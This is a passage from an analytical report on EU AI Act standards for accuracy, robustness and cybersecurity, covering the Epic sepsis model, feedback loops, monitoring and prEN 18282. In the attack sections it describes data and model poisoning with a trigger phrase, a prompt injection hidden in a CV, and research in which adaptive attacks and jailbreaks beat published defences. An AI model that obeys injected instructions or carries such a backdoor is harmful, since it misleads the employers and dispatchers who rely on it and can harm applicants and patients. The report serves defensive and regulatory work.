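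The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recognition system built for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone and English loanwords make recognition harder, but the system is meant to handle them, so coping with them is "in-domain" robustness. Austrian German is outside that domain. A provider can still test the system on Austrian German to show users how it performs, without promising that it will work.

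A shift in the mix of familiar inputs can raise a system's error rate. If a system misunderstands 4% of male callers and 8% of female callers, its error rate is 6% when callers are evenly split and 7.2% when four in five are women. Each call still resembles the training data, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag the change.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example from a deployed system is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

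They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure in Michigan was 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

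Distribution shift may explain only part of the gap, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The pandemic provided a clearer example of shift. COVID-19 causes many of the same symptoms as sepsis. In a study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% in the spring of 2020, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

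The model did little better in later tests. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that its performance varied widely between nine hospitals in one American network, and was worse where sepsis and cancer were more common. In a 2024 Michigan study, the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about the level of chance for those made before doctors had started to treat it. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic had already overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients.

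More recent work suggests that hospitals can handle some shifts if they monitor for them. In 2025, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues published a study of a model that predicted deaths in hospital, covering 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found harmful shifts linked to hospital type, where patients were admitted from, and laboratory tests. During the pandemic, the model improved when the team retrained it each time a monitor detected drift.

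A European standard could require providers to supply a test that each hospital or control room runs on its own records before using the system. Such a test would have exposed the problem in Michigan and taken some staff time.

### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

Retraining is a remedy for drift, but it can also create a feedback loop in which the system learns from its own mistakes. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), a catalogue of risks that the Act addresses, calls this self-reinforcing bias and lists it separately from lack of robustness.

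The first version of the ambulance software learned from correctly labelled recordings and misses 10 in every 100 cardiac arrests that people report through an interpreter. The provider then retrains it on the control room's own records, which contain the final ranking of each call. The record is right if a dispatcher corrected the mistake, but if nobody noticed, it lists a cardiac arrest as a call that was not urgent, and the next version learns to repeat the error.

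To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each new version misses as many cases as the records mislabelled, plus 10 of its own. If *m* is the number missed per 100 and *q* is the share of misses that dispatchers overlook, then:

next *m* = 10 + *q* × *m*

| Share overlooked | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
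| A quarter | 10 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Half | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20 |
| All | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Keeps rising |

The loop does limited damage if dispatchers stay attentive. If they come to trust the list and overlook half its errors, the miss rate eventually doubles. The provider may not notice, because the flawed records used for training are also used for testing. If the software misses 20 of 100 cardiac arrests and dispatchers catch 10 of those, the records contain 90 cardiac arrests with 10 misses, an apparent miss rate of 11%. If dispatchers catch none, the records contain no misses.

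The example of false crime reports in AESIA's guide has this difficulty. Officers enter the correct answer when the software makes a mistake, and the provider retrains the software on these corrections. But officers can correct only the mistakes they discover. If the software dismisses a genuine report and nobody investigates, the report stays in the records as false.

The remedy is to get some of the correct answers from a source that the software cannot influence. The control room could use hospital and death records, or have dispatchers rank a random sample of calls without seeing the software's estimate. The provider should also keep a fixed set of recordings with known outcomes and test every version on it. If a network keeps learning, the ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to test it on both the new data and the old. This also reveals catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses an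 old skill while learning a new one.

Article 15(4) mentions feedback loops only in systems that "continue to learn" after release. As Nolte and colleagues discuss, loops can occur both in online systems, which update themselves during use, and in offline ones, which developers train separately. The software in the example could be offline, with a new version each year, and its provider might argue that it does not continue to learn. AESIA recommends treating periodic retraining as continued learning too. That reading is more sensible, since the arithmetic is the same whether updates are nightly or yearly, but the robustness standard would need to specify which reading applies.

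### Monitoring after release

Drift and feedback loops develop after testing ends, so the provider has to keep monitoring the system. Article 72 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act.

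The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission was to adopt a binding template for the plan. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. The change gives providers more freedom to tailor their plans but will make the plans harder to compare.

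The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems. It excludes sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. The exclusion makes sense for investigations, but a provider may then know least about how its system performs where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

The ISO/IEC draft describes a simple procedure for networks that do not keep learning. The organisation regularly collects representative data from real use and tests the system against the same thresholds as before release, more often if the risk is high. But serious errors are rare. A control room that handles 1,000 cardiac arrests a year would expect to miss five in six months at a miss rate of 1%, and ten at 2%, so it could take half a year to notice that the miss rate had doubled.

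Changes in the inputs show up much faster. The provider can see within days that calls have become longer or that the software's confidence scores have fallen, though not whether it is making more mistakes. Under a good plan, these signs would prompt the provider to check a larger sample of calls against their outcomes. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* also calls for an assessor to confirm that such monitoring exists and to evaluate how the system behaves under a shift.

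### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider that fixes a problem may have to repeat the conformity assessment, because the fix may be a substantial modification. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change is also substantial if it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

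Applied to the ambulance software, this would probably mean:

- Monthly retraining on new calls, within limits that the provider documented and tested at the start, needs no new assessment.
- Replacing the model with one of a different design, which the provider had not planned, needs one if it affects accuracy or robustness.
- Using the rankings to decide who gets no ambulance needs one, even if the code stays the same.

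A change in the conditions around a system does not count as a modification under the Act, so it does not by itself trigger a new assessment. When COVID-19 arrived, the sepsis model stayed the same but its alerts became much less useful. Under the Act, the provider would have had to notice the decline through monitoring and take corrective action.

Much therefore depends on how broadly a provider may describe its planned changes, since "We will retrain the model to improve it" would cover almost anything. A standard could require the plan to state which data the provider will use, which tests each update must pass, the lowest acceptable result and how to return to the previous version. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a platform where parliaments in the EU exchange information.

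### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series offers

Until JTC 21 finishes its own standard, the most detailed international guidance on robustness testing is the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview. As Tamponi and colleagues explain, it distinguishes three kinds of method:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops when testers change the inputs.
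- Formal methods are mathematical proofs, which depend on restrictive assumptions.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

A statistical test of the ambulance software might compare its miss rates on 1,000 recordings with and without added traffic noise. In an empirical test, experienced dispatchers might listen to the calls the software got wrong and judge whether the errors were understandable.

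The quality of a statistical test depends on whether the changes to the input are realistic. AESIA suggests testing the crime report software by replacing 5% of the words in each report with random Spanish words. This would reveal a model that reacts to single keywords. It would show little about how the model handles a report by someone who is frightened or writing in a second language, because people's wording does not vary at random.

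The December 2025 draft of Part 3 sets out the statistical procedure. An organisation must define the conditions in which the system is intended to work, then test each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations, such as noise together with a bad connection. It must set and justify its thresholds before the assessment. If performance drops by less than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. The draft gives no figures for the threshold, only factors to consider, such as the task and good practice. A provider that could justify a drop of 20 percentage points could therefore call its software robust.

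Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Engineers might prove that changing the volume of a particular recording by up to 2 decibels cannot alter its ranking. Unlike a test, the proof covers every volume in that range, including those nobody tried. But it does not cover a change of 3 decibels or a different call. It also does not show that the ranking is right. If the software ranked the original recording too low, it will rank it too low at every volume in the range.

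Proofs over larger ranges quickly become difficult, and the ranges cover less than they seem to. Suppose a model uses 100 features of a call, and engineers prove a property over 90% of the possible values of each. The proof covers 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of all combinations. It could cover a much larger share of real calls, because they are not spread evenly over these combinations, but the proof cannot be used to calculate that share. AESIA acknowledges that local guarantees do not extend to other samples and suggests making the local tests as extensive as possible. More extensive tests help, though a new caller may still be unlike any in the tests. The ISO/IEC draft presents statistical methods as a complement to proofs, since they can test for failures far more widely but cannot guarantee that none remain.

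The series also covers only neural networks, so a provider that uses decision trees to score job applicants would need another basis for compliance. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* lists a project to adopt Part 2 as a European standard, but Tamponi and colleagues reported in November 2025 that it had not been adopted. The Commission has not cited any part of the series.

### What is public about the European robustness standard

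Very little is public about prEN 18229-5, the future European standard on robustness. DIN's page for the project does not even have an abstract.

According to the scope published by ISS, the older draft that combined accuracy and robustness would provide a framework containing "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors or applications. That method would matter more than the requirements, because it would determine what a provider of ambulance software has to test. The experts may or may not keep the method. They also seem to have been short of help. An undated appeal from StandICT.eu, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, said that the group was "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

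Anyone waiting for the standard therefore does not know:

- what it will mean to perform consistently, and over what period;
- which unusual conditions a provider must test, and who chooses them;
- how large a drop in performance is acceptable;
- when a provider may stop adding backups;
- whether periodic retraining counts as continued learning.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one standard for all sectors can answer such questions. They compare two studies of medical image recognition that used the same general type of neural network. Researchers looking for kidney cancer in tissue slides tested their network against six kinds of deliberate manipulation. Researchers looking for signs of tuberculosis trained theirs on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Each test suited its purpose but would have missed the danger the other was designed to find. If such similar systems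 need different tests, a common list of tests for medical images, job applications and lift doors would be very long or very vague.

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping a short general standard and adding standards for each field that list the relevant disturbances. A public collection of recommended tests, which the standards bodies would update as methods improve, would support both. The collection would help providers, but it could not easily have legal force, because the Commission reviews and cites a fixed text and would have to review the list again each time it changed, which could be every few months. Tamponi and colleagues accept this limit for methods that providers contribute, which would remain informative until the standards bodies adopted them. The standards for each field would therefore have to set most of the specific requirements, and JTC 21 has not yet finished the general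 standard.

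## Resistance to attack: the cybersecurity standard

Robustness tests deal with accidental conditions, such as a bad phone line or a failed server, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for conditions that the provider did not test. Nolte and colleagues trace unintended changes in a model's outputs to adversarial or non-adversarial factors, either of which can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. The ambulance software could therefore rank a call wrongly because of an unusual accent or a deliberate attack. Article 15(5) of the Act covers attacks, and the standard that will support it, prEN 18282, went to public enquiry in May 2026.

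### Five kinds of attack or weakness

Article 15(5), in the European Commission's edition, lists four kinds of attack and one kind of weakness, which could look like this:

- Data poisoning: an employee relabels old calls from one district as not urgent, so the next version of the ambulance software learns to rank that district's callers too low.
- Model poisoning: a free speech recogniser works normally except when it hears a particular phrase, because someone tampered with it before the provider built on it.
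- Adversarial example: someone wears a coat with a pattern designed to stop a camera from recognising them.
- Confidentiality attack: an outsider works out from the software's answers whether a certain patient's call was in the training data, or copies the model itself.
- Model flaw: the software puts every call that mentions chest pain first, and callers who find out jump the queue.

The draft's definitions differ slightly from the Act's. CEN-CENELEC extend data poisoning to data a system looks up while running, whereas the Act mentions only training data. They define an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with a "small perturbation". A caller who invents chest pain changes the input a great deal, so this definition would not cover her input. The draft's definition of model evasion does not limit the size of the change, and evasion and adversarial attacks appear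 under the same heading.

The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not name. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives an AI system instructions that conflict with its intended use. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the system will read. For example, an applicant might hide a sentence in her CV telling an AI hiring assistant to recommend her. The Act's phrase about inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is probably broad enough to include prompt injection.

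Model poisoning is hard for a provider to rule out alone when it uses a component made by someone else. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider that builds on a free, open-source speech recogniser may therefore have to check it for tampering without its developers' help.

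### The structure of prEN 18282

Most of the draft's clause texts are not public. The free part consists of the contents list, introduction, scope and about half of the definitions. The German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft, which was open for comment until 15 July 2026, costs at least €149.80. The headings show the order of work:

1. Describe the system's circumstances and its assets, meaning the things worth protecting (clause 6).
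2. Identify its vulnerabilities (clause 7).
3. Identify the threats (clause 8).
4. Decide which risks are relevant and which are acceptable (clause 9).
5. Select and implement measures (clause 10).
6. Test them (clause 11).
7. Document the results, including what users need to know (clause 12).

For the ambulance software, the assets would include the recordings, their labels and the model. If 40 employees can change the labels, that access is a vulnerability, and an employee with a grudge is a threat. The provider has a relevant risk if such an employee could change the labels and someone could be hurt as a result.

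Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is normative, but Annex A, which gives examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures, is only guidance. A provider may therefore have less freedom over what it protects than over which attacks it considers, although the section of clause 8 on the scope of threats could set a minimum range of attacks.

Clause 10, about twelve pages long, has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack or weakness. The draft defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempts, and "control" as limiting their consequences over time. The table gives invented examples of measures against tampered labels under each of the five headings.

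| Heading | What the ambulance provider could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Let only two named people change labels, and log every change |
| Detect | Compare a random sample of labels with hospital records |
| Respond | Stop retraining and return to the previous version of the model |
| Resolve | Find and correct the false labels, then retrain |
| Control | Put every unconscious patient first, whatever the model's estimate |

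The clause ends with about a page on threats to generative AI, including large language models, and doesn't use the five headings there. That is short, given that a hiring assistant built on a language model is exposed to prompt injection every time it reads a CV.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, covers only security problems specific to AI. If someone guesses an administrator's password and rearranges the list of calls, the attack doesn't involve the model, and the provider must use conventional security standards. Article 15(5) also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit any "system vulnerabilities", so a provider that followed only the draft would probably gain a presumption of conformity for just part of that paragraph of the Article.

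The draft is also unclear about whose losses count. It includes the Act's definition of risk, but it also defines cybersecurity risk as loss or disruption from an incident, and a note connects this with harm "to an organization". The draft standard on risk management, by contrast, excludes risks to organisations. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a provider that counted only its own losses could underrate an attack that harms other people, such as one that makes a hiring tool wrongly reject applicants. Clause 9 links the acceptance of security risks to the wider risk controls, which may resolve the conflict.

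According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But under a principle in the introduction, a provider that cannot reasonably implement a specific technique may use another if it documents why. Two providers could therefore follow the standard and have very different defences.

The flexibility is justified. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) warned in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, that some aspects of the subject were still under research and might not be mature enough to standardise exhaustively. They also found that existing standards seemed to lack metrics for robustness. Three years later, JTC 21 still describes the available techniques as unequally mature.

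### Testing under clause 11

Clause 11 is about three pages long. It begins with general requirements and "life cycle triggers", which are presumably the events that oblige a provider to test, such as release, retraining or a change of model. The most important question here is whether a newly published attack counts as a trigger, since it may make the last test result unreliable even though the system has not changed.

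The draft then lists the types of test. The explanations below are inferences from the headings and definitions.

| Type of test | What the testers would try to find out |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Whether tampered data or components could change the model's behaviour unnoticed |
| Adversarial | Whether specially designed inputs cause errors |
| Confidentiality | Whether outsiders could extract personal data or copy the model |
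| Model or algorithm exploitation | Whether outsiders could take advantage of existing flaws |
| Composite and red-team | Whether a combination of attacks, or skilled people acting as attackers, could succeed |

Adversarial testing has the most headings. The provider has to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and address assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can decide the result. Someone who can only phone the control room makes one attempt per call and never sees the ranking, while someone with a copy of the model can try millions of inputs. A provider that tests against the caller will report a much better result, but will be wrong about its security if a former employee has kept a copy of the model.

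Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. A standard for AI could similarly require at least one test in which the testers have full access to the model, and let the provider argue for assuming more limited access in other tests.

Red-team tests matter because real attackers combine methods. They might copy a model and then use the copy to prepare inputs that deceive the original. Separate tests for confidentiality and adversarial examples might each give a tolerable result even though the two attacks combined could do serious damage. A good red team also includes people who know the work, such as an experienced dispatcher who would know which false stories callers already tell to get an ambulance sooner.

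The clause ends with acceptance criteria. Their heading is on the same page as the headings for the two preceding types of test and the next clause, so the criteria fill less than a page. That leaves little room for separate limits for each kind of attack, so the provider will probably have to set most of them.

Other security standards do set limits, often in terms of the attacker's effort. Under EN 1627, the European standard for burglar-resistant doors, testers attack a door with a fixed set of tools, and a class 3 door must hold for five minutes. An AI standard could require software to withstand two skilled testers with full access for ten working days. The comparison is imperfect because an input that deceives one copy of a program will usually deceive every copy, whereas a burglar has to break each door separately.

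### Why security tests go out of date

Accuracy results last fairly well. If the ambulance software misses 1% of cardiac arrests this year, it will probably miss about 1% next year unless the callers or their circumstances change. Security results may not last as long, because attackers, unlike patients, study the software to find out which calls it gets wrong.

A limit on the failure rate that makes sense for accuracy may be far too loose for security, because an attacker can keep trying. If testers make 299 attack attempts of one kind and all of them fail, the provider can be 95% confident, by the calculation used for cardiac arrests, that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts, and a 99% chance within 459.

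The attacker can also switch to a method that the testers never tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study also included a competition with over 500 human participants, who together defeated every defence they faced.

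Earlier defences for image recognition had similar problems. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences just accepted at a leading conference, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they selected, although their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to them.

These researchers had more skill, time and access than most attackers will have, and they did not choose the defences at random. A weak defence can still stop casual attempts, and a recruiter may notice that a hiring assistant has recommended an absurd candidate. But the original tests, though mostly done in good faith, greatly overstated how well the defences would withstand determined attackers. A provider could make the same mistake and still have a complete, signed test report to show an inspector.

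To reduce this problem, a standard could require testers to know which defence they face and to design attacks against it. It could also require an expiry date for each result. The draft has a section on how threats evolve, but it is in Annex A, so a provider does not have to follow it.

### A guarantee against small changes

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, which later attackers cannot overturn. The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed rigorously in 2019. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Small changes by an attacker have little effect because the added noise is much larger.

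Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where:

- R is the guaranteed radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input.
- σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, or roughly how strong it is.
- p_A is the probability that the model gives the most common answer, A, for a noisy copy. Testers use a cautious low estimate.
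- p_B is the probability of the next most common answer, B. Testers use a cautious high estimate.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the lift camera sees a hand, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the model answers "hand" for 99% of the noisy copies and "empty" for 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326:

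R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

| p_A | p_B | R when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 |

A radius of 1.16 is small. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, the guarantee covers a change of just under 0.003 to every value, which nobody would see. But turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, and a sticker on the passenger's glove would alter hundreds of pixels.

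Stronger noise increases the radius if p_A and p_B stay the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models were right 67% of the time with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. The method is also too slow to use while a lift door is operating. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, and even then accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The provider could instead certify a set of test images in advance to learn how stable the model usually is.

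Like other formal proofs about a model's stability, the guarantee does not show that the model's answer is right. It also does not protect against poisoned training data or model theft. A standard could still use it as evidence for the narrow property it covers. The term "certified robustness" does not appear in any heading of prEN 18282.

### ETSI's baseline standard

Providers that want a finished European standard for AI security can already use EN 304 223. ETSI, the third official European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, adopted it on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2026), covers AI systems in general, except those that academics build only for research and do not intend to deploy. Its foreword does not mention a Commission request, but the foreword of prEN 18282 does.

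| | prEN 18282 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Adopted December 2025 |
| Length | About 55 pages | 16 pages |
| Main structure | Measures for five kinds of attack or weakness | 13 principles across five stages of a system's life |
| Testing | A clause with several types of test, attacker assumptions and acceptance criteria | One principle, with a separate document on assessing conformance |
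| Conventional security | Outside the scope | Includes principles on infrastructure, the supply chain and updates |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | Only if the Commission cites it | None |

A provider could use ETSI's principles for matters that prEN 18282 leaves out, such as securing the provider's servers, and for safely disposing of data and models at the end of their life. But an assessor could not determine from a principle of "appropriate testing and evaluation" alone which attacks a hiring tool should withstand.

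ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as "positioned to support" the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. JTC 21 experts contributed to the text, which builds on British government guidance. Because the standard is uncited, however, a provider can use it only as evidence of good practice.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, and it gives some providers another way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its Article 12, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, sets three conditions:

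- The product fulfils that law's essential cybersecurity requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes, such as those for handling vulnerabilities, fulfil them too.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The last condition means that a provider must address AI-specific security as well as passwords and updates. According to a recital of the law on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The provider therefore needs a way to test for both, and prEN 18282 may be the obvious choice once it is finished. Accuracy and robustness remain separate requirements, according to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, so ambulance software could be secure under both laws and still miss too many cardiac arrests.

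The 2026 amendments repeated the rule in Article 42 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council said they wanted to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 42* describes a third route in the same article. Certification under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme also gives a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the certificate covers.

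A provider that uses the Cyber Resilience Act usually still follows the AI Act's own assessment procedure, so a hiring software company can assess itself through internal control, without an outside assessor. The exception is products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as network management systems. If one of these is also a high-risk AI system under internal control, its cybersecurity must be assessed under the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures where that law requires them.

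Some providers cannot use this route because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, as Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* notes, and software offered purely as an online service may too. The timing is also awkward, because most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026) reports. The first supporting standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles, and more than 30 others are in preparation.

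The two laws may also be hard to reconcile on one technical point. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers should sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers can make adversarial examples for almost any ordinary image recognition model, so a strict reading could keep many of these models off the market. A looser reading would let a provider argue that a weakness is not exploitable in practice, for instance if a pressure sensor stops a lift door even when the image recognition fails. The Commission has planned guidelines on how the two laws interact, according to the IPEX document, and these could specify which reading applies.

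## Whether standards can specify safety

The drafts on risk, testing and security make providers set limits but mostly let them choose the figures. A sceptic can go further and argue that for many high-risk systems, no committee could write a standard that specifies safety:

1. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity.
2. A standard is therefore adequate only if following it reliably gives people the protection the law demands.
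3. For that, the standard needs a property that people can measure, a valid test of that property, and a threshold.
4. For many high-risk uses, at least one of these is missing.
5. So a system can conform to the standards and still be unsafe.

The toy standard has everything listed in the third premise. The property is the size of a loose part, the test is to drop the part into the cylinder, and the threshold is whether the part fits entirely inside.

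### What the presumption promises

The first premise is true, although the presumption is partial and rebuttable. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the presumption is useful in practice because the provider can point to a shared method that others have already evaluated, instead of defending its own line by line.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". No product standard prevents every accident, and the legislators did not expect the AI standards to do so. Article 82 of the Act requires authorities to act against systems that comply with the law but still present a risk. The law therefore already accepts the sceptic's conclusion that a conforming system can be unsafe. To have a real objection, the sceptic must show that patients or job applicants can infer little about a system's safety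 from its conformity.

A standard can also inherit gaps from the law it supports. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness and discrimination under the Act, gives the example of a law that requires tests for discrimination in a system's input data but not in its outputs. A standard supporting that law may not be able to go further, so it may create a "false sense of safety". A hiring tool could meet the standard with balanced training data and still recommend fewer women.

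### Whether a good process is enough

Defenders of standards can reject the third premise by arguing that a company that has to look for hazards, assign responsibility and investigate complaints will usually make safer products, even if nobody sets a threshold. EN 18286, the quality management standard, is based on this principle. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) identifies the weakness of such standards, which is that they govern whether a company manages risk but not what tests of its system reveal.

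There is no direct evidence yet from the AI Act on whether standards can specify safety, because no AI system can have been assessed for accuracy or robustness against a standard cited under the Act. The only cited standard is EN 18286, which an auditor can use to assess a provider's organisation but not those properties of its product. Researchers have tried substitutes for cited standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment of software that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It acknowledges that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and that using it does not fulfil the Act's assessment procedure.

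Workplace safety offers better evidence. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, was published in 1999 and has since been replaced by ISO 45001. It required companies to adopt certain procedures but not to reach a particular injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury figures changed. They estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%. Certified workplaces tended to be safer even before certification, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect.

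Other studies disagree. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved after certification at 211 American manufacturers, most of all where operations were complex and closely linked. But when Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, they found only a loose connection:

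| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was that certified firms had more deaths. Firms in dangerous industries were more likely to seek certification, so this does not show that certification makes work deadlier.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) found no overall effect in six Iranian companies. The injury rate at one of the three certified companies fell from 15.9 to 4.9 per 100 employees a year, but it was already falling before certification. Ghahramani and Summala suspected that companies left some injuries unrecorded, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification. *Enhancing OSH Performance*, a comparison of 100 organisations, found lower injury rates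 among those certified to ISO 45001, but such a comparison cannot show that certification was the cause.

The study by Viswanathan and colleagues has the strongest design of these, since it follows many workplaces over time and accounts for differences between them. It is good evidence that a process standard can reduce harm without setting a threshold, at least on average. The effect may be smaller for AI. A factory manager knows who was hurt and can find out why, whereas a hiring software company rarely learns which good applicants its product rejected. In addition, outside bodies certified the workplaces, while most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves.

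### The breast implant fraud

An audit of procedures can miss substandard materials, as it did at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited PIP's quality system, and the implants were legally on sale across the EU. French authorities established the fraud in 2010.

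The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) concerned a woman who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left it to national law to determine whether a negligent notified body must compensate patients.

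PIP deceived its auditors, so the case is weak evidence of how well process standards work in honest companies. But it shows that an auditor can approve a company's quality system without learning what is in the product. An AI provider could similarly test an expensive model and then sell a cheaper one. In one respect this would be easier to catch than PIP's use of the wrong silicone, because an inspector can take minutes to compute a digital fingerprint of the model file in use and compare it with the fingerprint in the test report. The inspector would need access to the file, which may be on another company's servers.

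The EU changed its medical device law in 2017 to require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. The legislators kept the audits of quality systems but no longer relied on them alone. The third premise therefore needs a similar correction. A good process can make a company's products safer on average, but someone has to test a product to know whether it is safe.

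### Where a property, test or threshold is missing

The fourth premise is true of some uses and not of others. The table gives a rough judgement for five of them.

| Use | Property to measure | Is there a valid test? | Is there an agreed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift camera that detects hands | Share of hands missed | Yes, in staged trials | Not for the camera, but standards limit the force of the door |
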